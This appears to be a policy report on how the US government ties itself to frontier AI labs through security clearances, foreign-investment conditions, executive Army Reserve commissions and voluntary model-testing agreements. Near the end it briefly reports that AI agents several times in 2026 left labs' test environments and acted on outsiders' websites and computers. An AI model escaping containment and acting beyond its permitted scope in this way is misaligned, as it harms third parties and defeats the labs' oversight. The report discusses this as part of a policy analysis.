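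A lab needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified material, and it can't apply for one itself. The federal rule *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) requires a government agency or a contractor with its own facility clearance to sponsor the lab. Sponsorship can begin while the lab is still bidding for a contract, but the lab must need the information for a legitimate government purpose. The main exception is a Homeland Security program that shares classified threat information with operators of critical infrastructure.

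The government then examines the company, usually through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The company must have a record of lawful conduct, operate in the United States and fill three posts with people cleared to the same level as the facility. The senior management official answers for the whole operation and may not delegate that responsibility. The facility security officer supervises protective measures, and another official runs a program to detect insider threats. One employee may fill more than one of these posts.

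Other powerful people can sometimes go without a clearance. eCFR's *Procedures* covers majority shareholders and anyone else who can influence the company's management or its classified work. The agency may require them to obtain clearances or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which they could harm the performance of classified contracts. A lab's board would struggle to affirm the second point about a chief executive who decides how its models are trained. The lab could put the classified work in a subsidiary, since the government examines parent and subsidiary separately. Google has served government customers through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, since 2022.

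Elon Musk's case shows that an owner can have less access to classified information than his employees. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Musk held a Top Secret clearance, but that lawyers for SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had advised against seeking higher access for him because he would be asked about drug use and foreign contacts.

A company with foreign investors must declare them. The government asks whether any foreign interest could use its power over the company to gain access to secrets or damage classified work. If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, it may be enough for the board to pass a resolution that names the shareholder and certifies every year that it has no such access. Foreign investors with a board seat or effective control face stricter terms, such as the agreements on outside directors that govern foreign-owned defense contractors.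 SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi have invested in OpenAI, and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. As minority holders they would probably fall under the lighter terms, but the government can also ask a company to restructure its debts or reduce its foreign income. A company that refuses acceptable terms loses its eligibility.

The lab's request for an individual matters only after that. The lab must determine that the employee needs classified information for a contract, and the employee fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, travel, money, drug use and past conduct. The lab's security officer checks that the form is complete and may not use it for anything else. Government investigators verify the answers, and adjudicators decide whether access is clearly consistent with national security. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

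Under the eCFR, an employee who receives a favorable decision must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular classified information before getting access to it. The standard agreement binds the signer during access and "at all times thereafter", so an engineer who leaves a lab after a year must still keep the information secret decades later.

Checks on cleared staff continue for as long as they hold a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate contractors' staff every several years, but it now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records can raise an alert at any time. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (Federal Register, 2020) also requires cleared employees to report foreign travel and foreign contacts. Government inspectors review the company periodically, sometimes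 without notice, and may search any area it controls, although they must try not to intrude on employees' personal belongings.

### How long it takes

Early in fiscal year 2026, the fastest 90 percent of industry cases took 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). DCSA later began reporting the average for all cases, which was 243 days for Top Secret. ClearanceJobs warns that the two Top Secret figures are not directly comparable because the older one left out the slowest cases.

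Most of the delay now comes from adjudication. In the newer figures, investigation of a Top Secret case averages 97 days and adjudication 126. The gap is wider for Secret cases, at 59 days and 117. Early in 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* announced the fastest investigations in more than a decade, but applicants gain little if adjudication then takes four months. GAO found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

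A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, which is a long time at a frontier lab. At that pace, an engineer whose case opened on April 1, 2026, would have received one on November 30. During that time, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models and then eased the restriction, and the president created the Super Intelligence Force. The government can shorten the wait by granting temporary access, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing adverse. Without temporary access, a lab that first seeks clearances after an emergency begins will probably get them too late to help.

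### Cleared staff at the labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how many of their employees hold clearances. This is partly because secrecy rules bar contractors from using their facility clearances for advertising, though contractors may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance.

Company statements only partly show which lab staff hold security clearances. OpenAI said in January 2025 that researchers with clearances would advise on safety when the US national laboratories used its models for work on nuclear security. When it agreed in February 2026 to deploy models on the Pentagon's classified network, it said that cleared engineers would help the government and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. Google announced in 2025 that its cloud system for isolated networks had authorization for Secret and Top Secret missions. The company could not support those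 missions without cleared staff.

Anthropic's cleared staff became an issue in its lawsuit over the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon had cited the company's many foreign employees, including Chinese nationals, as a security risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector business, responded in a March 2026 court declaration that cleared personnel had built its models for classified environments. He said that, to his knowledge, this was true of no other AI company. Both claims can be true, because a company can have cleared staff working on its government models and foreign nationals working on the commercial models they are derived from.

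### What the state gets from a cleared engineer

Clearing lab staff lets the government learn more about them. An investigator may find debts, undeclared foreign contacts or lies on a form that a lab's recruiters would miss, and continuous vetting may reveal problems that began after hiring. The secrecy agreement also gives the government legal remedies against anyone who breaks it.

Clearances also let officials privately show an engineer evidence that a foreign service is trying to steal model weights, and the engineer can explain whether the suspected method would work. The senior management official, who is responsible for the facility, must consider classified threat reports when making decisions. This requirement gives the government a way to reach that official, though only to protect classified information.

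A cleared engineer who learns of a planned attack from a classified briefing cannot warn uncleared colleagues who guard the same servers unless officials release a version they may read. Similarly, if government testers use classified methods to find a dangerous capability in a model, the engineer may know that the model is dangerous but be unable to explain why to an uncleared director who has to vote on its release.

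A security clearance requires lab employees to report their foreign contacts to the government, but not a surprising result in a training run. Signing a nondisclosure agreement to protect the government's secrets doesn't release them from the employment contracts that protect the lab's. An official who wants to know about an unreleased commercial model still needs the lab's permission or some other legal power.

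Clearing a lab's staff also does not bring its main products under government control. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. If a lab trained a version of its model on secret data for an intelligence agency, officials could classify that version. The commercial model it was based on would ordinarily remain the lab's property, and the lab could release it without asking the agency.

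### A team of 1,000

If officials still wanted clearances for a lab's whole research team, say 1,000 people, citizenship would be the first obstacle. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains that an executive order limits ordinary clearances to US citizens.

No lab publishes its researchers' citizenship, but there is evidence on where people in the field studied. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, examined researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. In a team of 1,000 with the same makeup, 370 members would have American first degrees and 630 would not.

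Some people with foreign degrees are American citizens, so the second number overestimates the non-citizens. If all 370 graduates of American colleges were citizens and half of the others had since become citizens, the team would have 685 citizens and 315 non-citizens. If only a fifth of the others had, it would have 496 citizens and 504 non-citizens. Naturalization normally requires several years of permanent residence, which people born in China or India often wait many years to get, so the lower number of citizens is plausible for a young team.

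The government can give a non-citizen a limited access authorization, but only in rare cases where a contract urgently needs that person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization cannot cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government could not release to the person's country. A British researcher at Google DeepMind might qualify for a narrow project, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not.

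Even the 496 or 685 citizens could not all apply. Under the rule, contractors may request clearances only for the minimum number of employees their work requires and may not build up a "cache" of cleared staff. A classified contract that needed 40 researchers would justify about 40 requests, or 4 percent of the team. Some applicants might also be denied, because adjudicators consider foreign relatives and recent drug use, or withdraw rather than describe either to the government.

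Compulsory clearances for key researchers, one of Cheng and Katzke's levers, may be feasible for a small group working on the most dangerous systems. Requiring them for this whole team would exclude between a third and a half of its members. Many of those excluded could find work at a foreign lab, so a requirement meant to protect the lab's secrets would send some of the people who know them abroad.

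### Withdrawal as a punishment

The government can revoke a security clearance, and courts have been reluctant to review its reasons. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and then removed him from his job because it required one. He appealed to the board that reviews such dismissals. According to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, the Supreme Court held that the board could not judge the merits of the denial unless Congress clearly allowed it, since predicting whether someone might compromise secrets is the executive branch's job. Later courts have heard some related claims, but only where they could decide them without second-guessing that prediction.

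Contractors' employees have had some protection since 1959. The Navy had revoked the clearance of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer at a private company, largely on the word of informants he could not confront, and he lost his job as a result. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized this procedure. President Dwight Eisenhower responded with an order that gives contractors' employees a hearing, with limited exceptions. A hearing helps someone whose record officials have misread, but it is less useful when the president has already decided the outcome.

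In the most famous withdrawal of a clearance, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's in 1954 after hearings that focused partly on his opposition to a rapid program to build the hydrogen bomb. The government lost the advice of the man who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary vacated the decision, finding that the commission had used a flawed process.

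President Trump has targeted the clearances of whole organizations. In an April 2025 memorandum, he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency in Trump's first term and had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The memorandum also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect. Its shares fell about 7 percent the next day, when the whole market was falling. Although the suspension did little damage to the company's classified work, Krebs resigned within a week to fight the government's action without involving the company.

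Law firms faced more severe orders. Trump's order of March 6, 2025, against Perkins Coie and similar orders against Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sought to suspend their lawyers' clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Paul Weiss made a deal with the president after receiving a similar order, and eight other firms made deals to avoid orders. Together the nine promised him free legal work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

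All four law firms that sued won. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court (2025) in Washington called the order against Perkins Coie an "unprecedented attack" on the principle that lawyers must be independent and told officials to disregard the order. Three other judges ruled similarly. In March 2026 the Justice Department said it would drop its appeals, then decided to continue them. It also appealed a ruling barring the government from stripping the Washington lawyer Mark Zaid of his clearance, according to TheNigeriaLawyer's *Trump administration loses bid to delay appeals over law firm executive orders*.

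Three appeal judges heard the cases on May 14, 2026. Paul Clement, who represents the firms, argued that the orders had replaced individual judgment with punishment. He said one Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive personal review, then lost it when the president suspended the clearances of everyone at the firm. The Texas Lawbook reports his claim that this broke with a practice followed continuously since the Second World War. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that an administration lawyer told the judges a president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision.

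The judges pressed both sides on the president's power over clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. They had apparently not ruled by November 19, when Clement said he could imagine the case reaching the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeal judges divided (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). The government may win on clearances even if it loses on the rest, because *Egan* supports it most strongly there. In September 2026, a divided panel of the same appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national-security grounds for excluding Claude from its supply chain (Lyskawa, 2026, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

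The government could pressure a lab by threatening the clearances of a few indispensable people. If it withdraws a key manager's temporary eligibility, the company must remove that person from the post or lose its temporary facility clearance. An officer's loss of a full clearance can also endanger the company's eligibility, according to the National Law Review article. So officials could force a lab to choose between an executive and its classified contracts without giving it an order about its models.

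The money at stake is small for the largest labs. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 700 times that. A lab may still fear the publicity, further punishments, and the loss of access for engineers who joined partly to do national-security work. The law-firm orders combined several penalties, so nobody can tell how many of the nine deals would have happened if the orders had threatened only clearances.

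### The listening device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, with trying to intercept conversations in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to UA.News' *OpenAI engineer charged in US over listening device*, prosecutors allege that he installed a recording device around September 28 in the room, which he had no permission to enter. Security staff found it two days later, plugged into a USB port behind a television and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI said it also found a second device in his bag.

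The charge has not been proven in court. Quinn reports in *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters* that OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States. Asianet Newsable notes that Clayton did not call it state-sponsored.

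The case raises the question of whether the state should vet lab employees who never see classified information. Many of them handle things a foreign intelligence service would want. The room at OpenAI was used to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the complaint. If clearances covered only 40 people on a government project, the state would not vet most of the people who can enter a lab's offices.

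A clearance requirement would have excluded Alfozan and every other Saudi on the staff because of their nationality, whatever their intentions. A background check might have found nothing. Investigators have not publicly suggested that his past contained a warning sign, and a search of the premises and OpenAI's analysis of the device led to his arrest. If the allegation is true, stricter control of the conference room might have prevented the recording more reliably than a background check.

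Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had worked at the company for about three years before he began copying its AI trade secrets in 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Checks at hiring could hardly have detected a theft he had not yet begun, although monitoring his file transfers and outside business activities might have. Government clearance doesn't guarantee that staff won't take secrets either, as Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files.

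Other industries screen staff without requiring citizenship. Operators of American nuclear power plants must check the background of anyone who wants unescorted access, using a psychological assessment and an FBI check of criminal records, and then watch for changes in behavior. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins cannot give people access until the FBI has screened them against a list of legal bars, which excludes some foreign nationals but not all. An AI lab could use either scheme to screen the people who can copy its weights or enter its most sensitive rooms, without requiring the whole team to obtain clearances.

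Such screening would give the state power over hiring at private labs, and officials could misuse it to keep out a critic or delay a rival's recruits. A narrow list of disqualifying facts, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the agency would guard against this. The deference to the executive in *Egan* would be a poor model for a system that covered thousands of people who had never sought access to government secrets.

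### How informal the tie is

A clearance resembles an informal tie in how it begins and ends. No law requires a lab to seek classified work, and its employees may decline to apply for clearances. A company with a facility clearance may ask the government to terminate it, provided that it returns or disposes of the classified material it holds.

Between those points the state has formal powers to decide which people qualify, set conditions on foreign investors, inspect the premises and end the arrangement against the lab's wishes. A friendly director cannot do any of this on the government's behalf. These powers last only while the lab wants classified business, and they concern the protection of government information, so they resemble license conditions on one part of the company more than control over the whole.

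Congress went much further with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret nuclear information that is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if a private person does so without government money or help. Under a similar law for AI, lab researchers would need the government's permission to read their own results. The state could then use clearances to control who works on frontier models at all, and labs could no longer escape the system by giving up their government contracts.

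## Technology executives as Army Reserve officers

Lab staff with clearances must protect the government's secrets. Executives who join Detachment 201 also swear an officer's oath and accept military orders for a few days a year. The unit therefore looks like the strongest of the informal ties, so it matters which companies its members work for, what they do for the Army and how far military authority over them extends.

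### Seven lieutenant colonels

The Army swore in four executives on June 13, 2025. Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, and Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, was advising Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by other former OpenAI staff. Three more joined on June 10, 2026. Dane Knecht and Sam Pullara are the chief technology officers of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, and Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm. Serkan Piantino co-founded Facebook's AI research group and later ran products at Reddit.

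According to Baker (2026), in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*, all seven executives entered as lieutenant colonels, a rank that most officers need more than a decade to reach. The rank carries less influence inside the Pentagon, where generals and senior civilians make the decisions. Colonel is the highest rank the law allows for a direct commission, and appointing the executives as colonels would have required Senate confirmation.

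According to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026), the 2026 group signed eight-year contracts as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists whom the Army assigns individually rather than as part of a local unit. They must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, and may work remotely. If all seven executives served only the minimum, the Army would get 784 hours a year, about two-fifths of one full-time job.

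Their training is short too. New officers who enter by direct commission normally attend a six-week course, but the 2025 group had two weeks, partly online. The 2026 group is training online and in person at Fort Benning, Georgia. They must still pass annual fitness tests, qualify with a weapon and learn to respond to chemical and nuclear hazards.

The Army has described their work only in outline. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the 2025 group with influencing analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's arsenals and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and defense against drones. In an interview cited in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the four had helped send software developers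 to combat units such as the 4th Infantry Division and had helped adapt self-driving technology for flying and seagoing robots.

These jobs are useful to an army but have little to do with supervising AI companies. Nothing on the Army's list concerns releasing a frontier model, protecting its weights or reporting incidents at a lab.

### Where the members work now

Accounts of the unit differ on Weil's job. In June 2026, Sampson and MeriTalk both still described him as OpenAI's chief product officer. By then he had moved to the company's science project and then, on April 17, announced his departure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). The Army's June release calls him a former OpenAI executive. In July he joined the board of Stoke Space, a rocket company, according to Financial Express' *Former OpenAI executive joins $1.34 bn ‘SpaceX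 competitor’ Sam Altman wanted* (2026). In October he launched Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry and has raised $215 million, according to Stanciuc's *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (2026).

McGrew has also founded Arda, which makes AI software for factories and raised $232 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*).

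| Officer | Position when commissioned | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Same |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | Same |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Founder, Warp Sciences; director, Stoke Space |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab | Founder, Arda |
| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | Same |
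| Sam Pullara | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | Same |
| Serkan Piantino | Former Reddit executive; the Army named no current employer | Unknown |

In June 2025, two frontier labs, OpenAI and Meta, had employees in the unit. By December 2026, only Meta did, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had none. If Thinking Machines Lab also counts as a frontier lab, its link to the unit was at most McGrew's role as an adviser, which he may have given up when he founded Arda.

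Weil's departure from OpenAI shows a weakness of any tie that depends on one person. The Army's contract is with Weil, so its link to OpenAI ended when he changed jobs about ten months after taking the oath, although his obligation to the Army lasts for years. The Army did not restore that link when it chose the 2026 group.

### Younger officers and a Navy unit

The Army also recruits less senior technologists through a wider direct-commission program. People with three to five years in technology can enter as lieutenants or captains and serve in operational units, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. Direct commissions usually number fewer than 50 a year, mostly for doctors, lawyers and chaplains. Entry used to take about eighteen months, and the Army says its experience with Detachment 201 helped persuade it to cut the wait to about six.

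The Navy has begun a similar program. Harper (2026), in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*, reports that the Navy Innovation Unit will pair 15 existing reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies with 10 founders and chief executives from outside. The newcomers will enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders, the Navy's equivalents of major and lieutenant colonel. About 300 people applied for the 10 places. Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary in charge, wants people who can move in and out of government while keeping a base in the private sector.

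These programs could eventually reach more lab employees than Detachment 201 does, including engineers who work with models every day. Neither service has said how many of its recruits come from frontier labs. Both are recruiting people to fix military problems, and a captain assigned to an infantry division would have no duties involving his civilian employer.

### What the conflict-of-interest law requires

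The main conflict-of-interest rule is 18 U.S.C. 208, the criminal statute that also limits what a government adviser on OpenAI's nonprofit board may do. It forbids executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know it would affect their own finances. The finances of a spouse, a minor child, an employer, or a company they serve as a director count as their own, as do those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Violators face up to a year in prison, or five years if they acted willfully. The law covers Reserve officers on short training duty as "special government employees", the category for temporary advisers.

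Most cases depend on two of the statute's terms. Taking part includes giving advice or a recommendation, so an officer can break the law without the power to choose a supplier. A particular matter focuses on specific parties, as a contract does, or on an identifiable group, such as the makers of one kind of product. Broad policy that affects a large and varied part of the public does not count.

If a general asked Bosworth how the Army should recruit programmers, he could answer freely. If the general asked what a soldier's headset should be able to do while Meta was helping to build one for the Army, Bosworth would have to decline. A question about the Army's drone strategy falls between these cases, and a lawyer would want to know how many companies the strategy would affect and whether Meta was among them. Watchdogs read the law broadly. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Complaint to DOJ Inspector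 General Regarding Deputy AG Todd Blanche* argues that Blanche may have violated the law by issuing a prosecution policy that helped the digital-asset industry while he owned digital assets.

The Army's account of these duties has changed. In June 2025, press reports said that the four officers would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department. Army spokesman Steve Warren responded to concerns by saying that they were not making acquisition decisions, but an officer can violate the statute by giving advice alone. Colonel Dave Butler, spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, promised firewalls and said the work would not center on large purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (2025).

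A year later another spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that recusal from any matter affecting members' financial interests "is mandatory". He said members file a confidential financial disclosure (OGE Form 450) and take ethics training every year, lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from selecting vendors. When the 2026 group was commissioned, officials were still reviewing its disclosure forms and had not assigned its members to projects.

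The two positions are closer than they sound. The statute has always restricted what Sankar does as an officer, regardless of what the Army's spokesmen said in 2025, but it leaves him free to sell Palantir's software to the Pentagon as an executive. A related law, 18 U.S.C. 205, stops officials from representing outside parties to the government, but for advisers who serve 60 days or fewer in a year it covers only matters they have worked on as officials. Sankar could therefore advise on recruitment in uniform one week and present a Palantir product to the Army the next.

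Outsiders cannot check how well the system works. Form 450 is confidential and omits the value of an official's assets, while generals and senior civilians file a public form that includes it. The Army has published no list of members' recusals or tasks. The public could request a copy of any waiver granted to a member, but the Army can grant one only if it finds that the interest is too small to affect the official's judgment. That would be hard to justify for Sankar, who holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. Part-time pay at his rank is roughly $10,000 a year, and he has promised to donate it to a soldiers' charity.

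The Next Web also reports that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, urged the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments violate conflict-of-interest law. The inspector general has announced no outcome. Only the Justice Department can bring charges under the statute.

### Contracts before and after the oath

Critics of the unit point to the contracts that members' companies have won. The largest are Palantir's.

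| Date | Company | Award |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Palantir | Army intelligence analytics, up to $823 million |
| December 2024 | Palantir | Army data platform, up to $619 million |
| May 2025 | Palantir | $795 million added to the ceiling of the Maven contract |
| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI | AI prototypes for the Defense Department, up to $200 million |
| August 2025 | Palantir | Army-wide purchasing agreement, up to $10 billion over ten years |
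| September 2025 | Anduril, with Meta as partner | Prototype of an Army headset, $159 million |

The timing of the deals understandably looked bad. OpenAI received its award three days after Weil took his oath, and the $10 billion agreement came about seven weeks after Sankar took his. Meta and the defense company Anduril had announced their partnership about two weeks before Bosworth joined.

But agencies take months to negotiate large contracts, so officials must have settled most of the terms of OpenAI's award before Weil joined. Companies with nobody in the unit won contracts that were as large or larger. In July 2025 the same Pentagon office that had hired OpenAI gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling. Rivet received $195 million for its own version of the Army headset, more than Anduril and Meta did. These amounts give no evidence that Weil or Bosworth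 brought his employer an advantage.

No similar comparison exists for Palantir's $10 billion agreement, because no competitor received one like it. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts, and $10 billion is the most the Army may spend under it, not a promised sum. Palantir had been a major Army supplier for years, a position it won partly by suing the Army in 2016 for refusing to consider commercial software. The Army may also have picked executives from companies it already relied on, in which case the contracts led to the commissions. Goldman and his co-authors could measure the value of political connections because an election suddenly changed those connections, and nothing comparable has happened here.

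This neither proves favoritism nor rules it out. Nearly two dozen officials, congressional aides and analysts who spoke anonymously to reporters in 2025 mostly liked the idea of the unit but worried about the ethics. Some officials feared that competitors would suspect favoritism in every later award. Even if unfounded, that suspicion could reduce competition, since a company that thinks the result is settled may not bid.

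The newer businesses deserve more attention than they have had. According to UA.News' *Arda raises $230 million at a $1.5 billion valuation*, McGrew says that Arda can help engineers build assembly lines for weapons and drones, and that Anduril already uses its models. The 2025 group advised on munitions supply chains and industrial investment, among other subjects. Nobody has suggested that McGrew broke a rule, and the Army has not said which officer did which work, but his Army service and his business now overlap more than they did when he was advising an AI startup. Raptor Group's *Former OpenAI exec Kevin Weil is now on the board* notes that military contracts will also be important to Stoke Space. The Space Force admitted the company to its launch program in March 2025, with a first order of $5 million, more than a year before Weil became a director.

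### How far military authority reaches

A commission gives the state some power over an executive that an advisory council seat does not. An officer who disobeys a lawful order can face a court-martial, and he can resign before his eight years are up only if the Army accepts. If the president declares a national emergency, the government can call reservists to active duty for up to two years without their consent, and Miller described the executives as "deployable assets".

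These powers have narrow limits. Reservists, unlike retired generals such as Nakasone, come under military law only while on duty, which for Bosworth may mean fourteen days a year. An order must also relate to military duty and, under the military's manual, may not interfere with a person's private affairs without a valid military purpose.

If a general ordered Bosworth to give the Army an unreleased Meta model, Bosworth could face a lawsuit or prosecution for stealing trade secrets if he obeyed without the company's permission. The general would have a strong case for asking Meta for the model but no authority to demand it. Mobilizing Bosworth would only take him away from his job, and Meta would carry on under someone else. Pentagon rules also let private employers ask the department to release essential employees from the reserves it would call up first.

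An executive's Reserve status places one legal duty on the employer. Under a 1994 law, companies must give reservists leave for military service, take them back afterward and not penalize them for serving. The same duty applies to a supermarket that employs a reserve sergeant, and it gives the government no say in how the employer's business runs.

The ethics rules weaken the tie further, because the more strictly the Army enforces recusal, the less the unit can serve as a channel between the government and a lab. An official who wanted to use the unit to influence Meta would naturally turn to Bosworth, who works there. But a request about Meta's models would affect the company's finances, so Bosworth would have to stay out of it as an officer. Miller said that Sankar "cannot deal with any program AI" in his reserve role and had helped with managing talent instead.

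Informal influence could still pass both ways. A general who has worked with Bosworth will find it easier to call him, and executives learn what the Army is likely to need, which helps a supplier even if they never misuse a confidential document. A commission may also change opinion inside a company. Computer Weekly's *Silicon Valley execs sworn in to US Army reserves specialist unit* presented the 2025 ceremony as a sign that attitudes toward military work were softening in the technology sector. In 2018, employee protests led Google to withdraw from Project Maven. Staff may hesitate to repeat such protests where a senior executive is an Army officer, though no study has tested this.

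DefenseScoop asked why the executives could not advise the Army as civilians. Miller replied that they wanted to serve in uniform and that soldiers treat someone in uniform differently. Neither reason has much to do with the labs. The Army gains officers whom its units will listen to, but the government could have gotten the same technical advice from a civilian board.

### Businessmen in uniform in the Second World War

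Butler told Breaking Defense that there was "plenty of precedent" for the unit, but that the country used to do this only in wartime. However, David Sarnoff, then a senior executive of the Radio Corporation of America, became a lieutenant colonel in the Signal Corps Reserve in 1924, when the country was at peace. He stayed at the company, which he later led, and it became an important military supplier. The wartime cases are better known, and officials at the time argued about them openly.

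In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to help organize arms production. Knudsen gave up his post and worked for the government full-time. In January 1942 Roosevelt replaced the production office that Knudsen helped to run and commissioned him as a lieutenant general, four ranks above the executives of Detachment 201. Knudsen spent most of the war visiting factories to clear up delays. General Motors became the largest military contractor of the war, with about $13.8 billion in contracts, but it was also the country's largest manufacturer, so its contracts are no better evidence of favoritism than Palantir's.

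Other businessmen stayed on their companies' payrolls while they worked in Washington. The government paid them a dollar a year, because federal law generally bars agencies from accepting unpaid work. These "dollar-a-year men" resembled the members of Detachment 201 more than Knudsen did, but they worked full-time and had authority over production.

A Senate committee under Harry Truman, created in 1941 to investigate defense spending, attacked the practice in its report of January 1942. It objected that the men saw problems from their own industries' point of view, that those from large companies tended to think only such companies could fill defense orders, and that they learned early what the government planned to buy. It did not accuse most of them of dishonesty. Donald Nelson, the new head of war production, told the committee that he could not hire enough experienced managers on government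 salaries. Truman disliked the practice but let it continue, and Nelson's rules barred the men from deciding matters that directly affected their own companies. The Army's recusal rule is the same kind of compromise. Truman's committee, however, could demand documents and question the men's superiors in public, while most of Detachment 201's work is not visible to the public.

Knudsen's experience also suggests that personal ties have limits. In the spring of 1941 he persuaded the carmakers, most of whose leaders he knew, to cut production by a fifth in the next model year so that factories could turn to weapons. They still made more than three million cars that year. Civilian production stopped in February 1942, when the government ordered it to. The order does not deserve all the credit, because the attack on Pearl Harbor had by then changed the industry's attitude. But the carmakers had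 kept making civilian cars throughout the eighteen months before the attack, even though the most respected man in their business was asking for their cooperation from inside the government.

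## What the government learns, and when

Army commissions, board seats and security clearances do not oblige executives to report on their employers. Advocates of informal ties can still hope that people who know each other will share bad news early, and events in 2026 partly test that hope. Several times that year, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on their own) left labs' test environments and acted on other people's websites and computers. The dates when the labs found out and told those affected show how quickly the news traveled.

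### Voluntary channels

The government gets information through testing agreements as well as personal ties. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing center, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The labs saw partnership as a way to avoid harsher measures, so the threat of formal power helped create these voluntary agreements.

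Officials learn something about new models from testing. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5 and received approval before releasing it on June 9, according to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald. But the Commerce Department restricted the model soon afterward.

Trump's June 2 order added a second channel, through which labs may show certain models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order does not require a license, and The Cairo Review calls the arrangement "state access without formal state control". The order also provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has a say in developing it, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. A separate national security directive gave agencies until October to set up a program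 in which they and the labs would share threat intelligence and jointly test models for weaknesses, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

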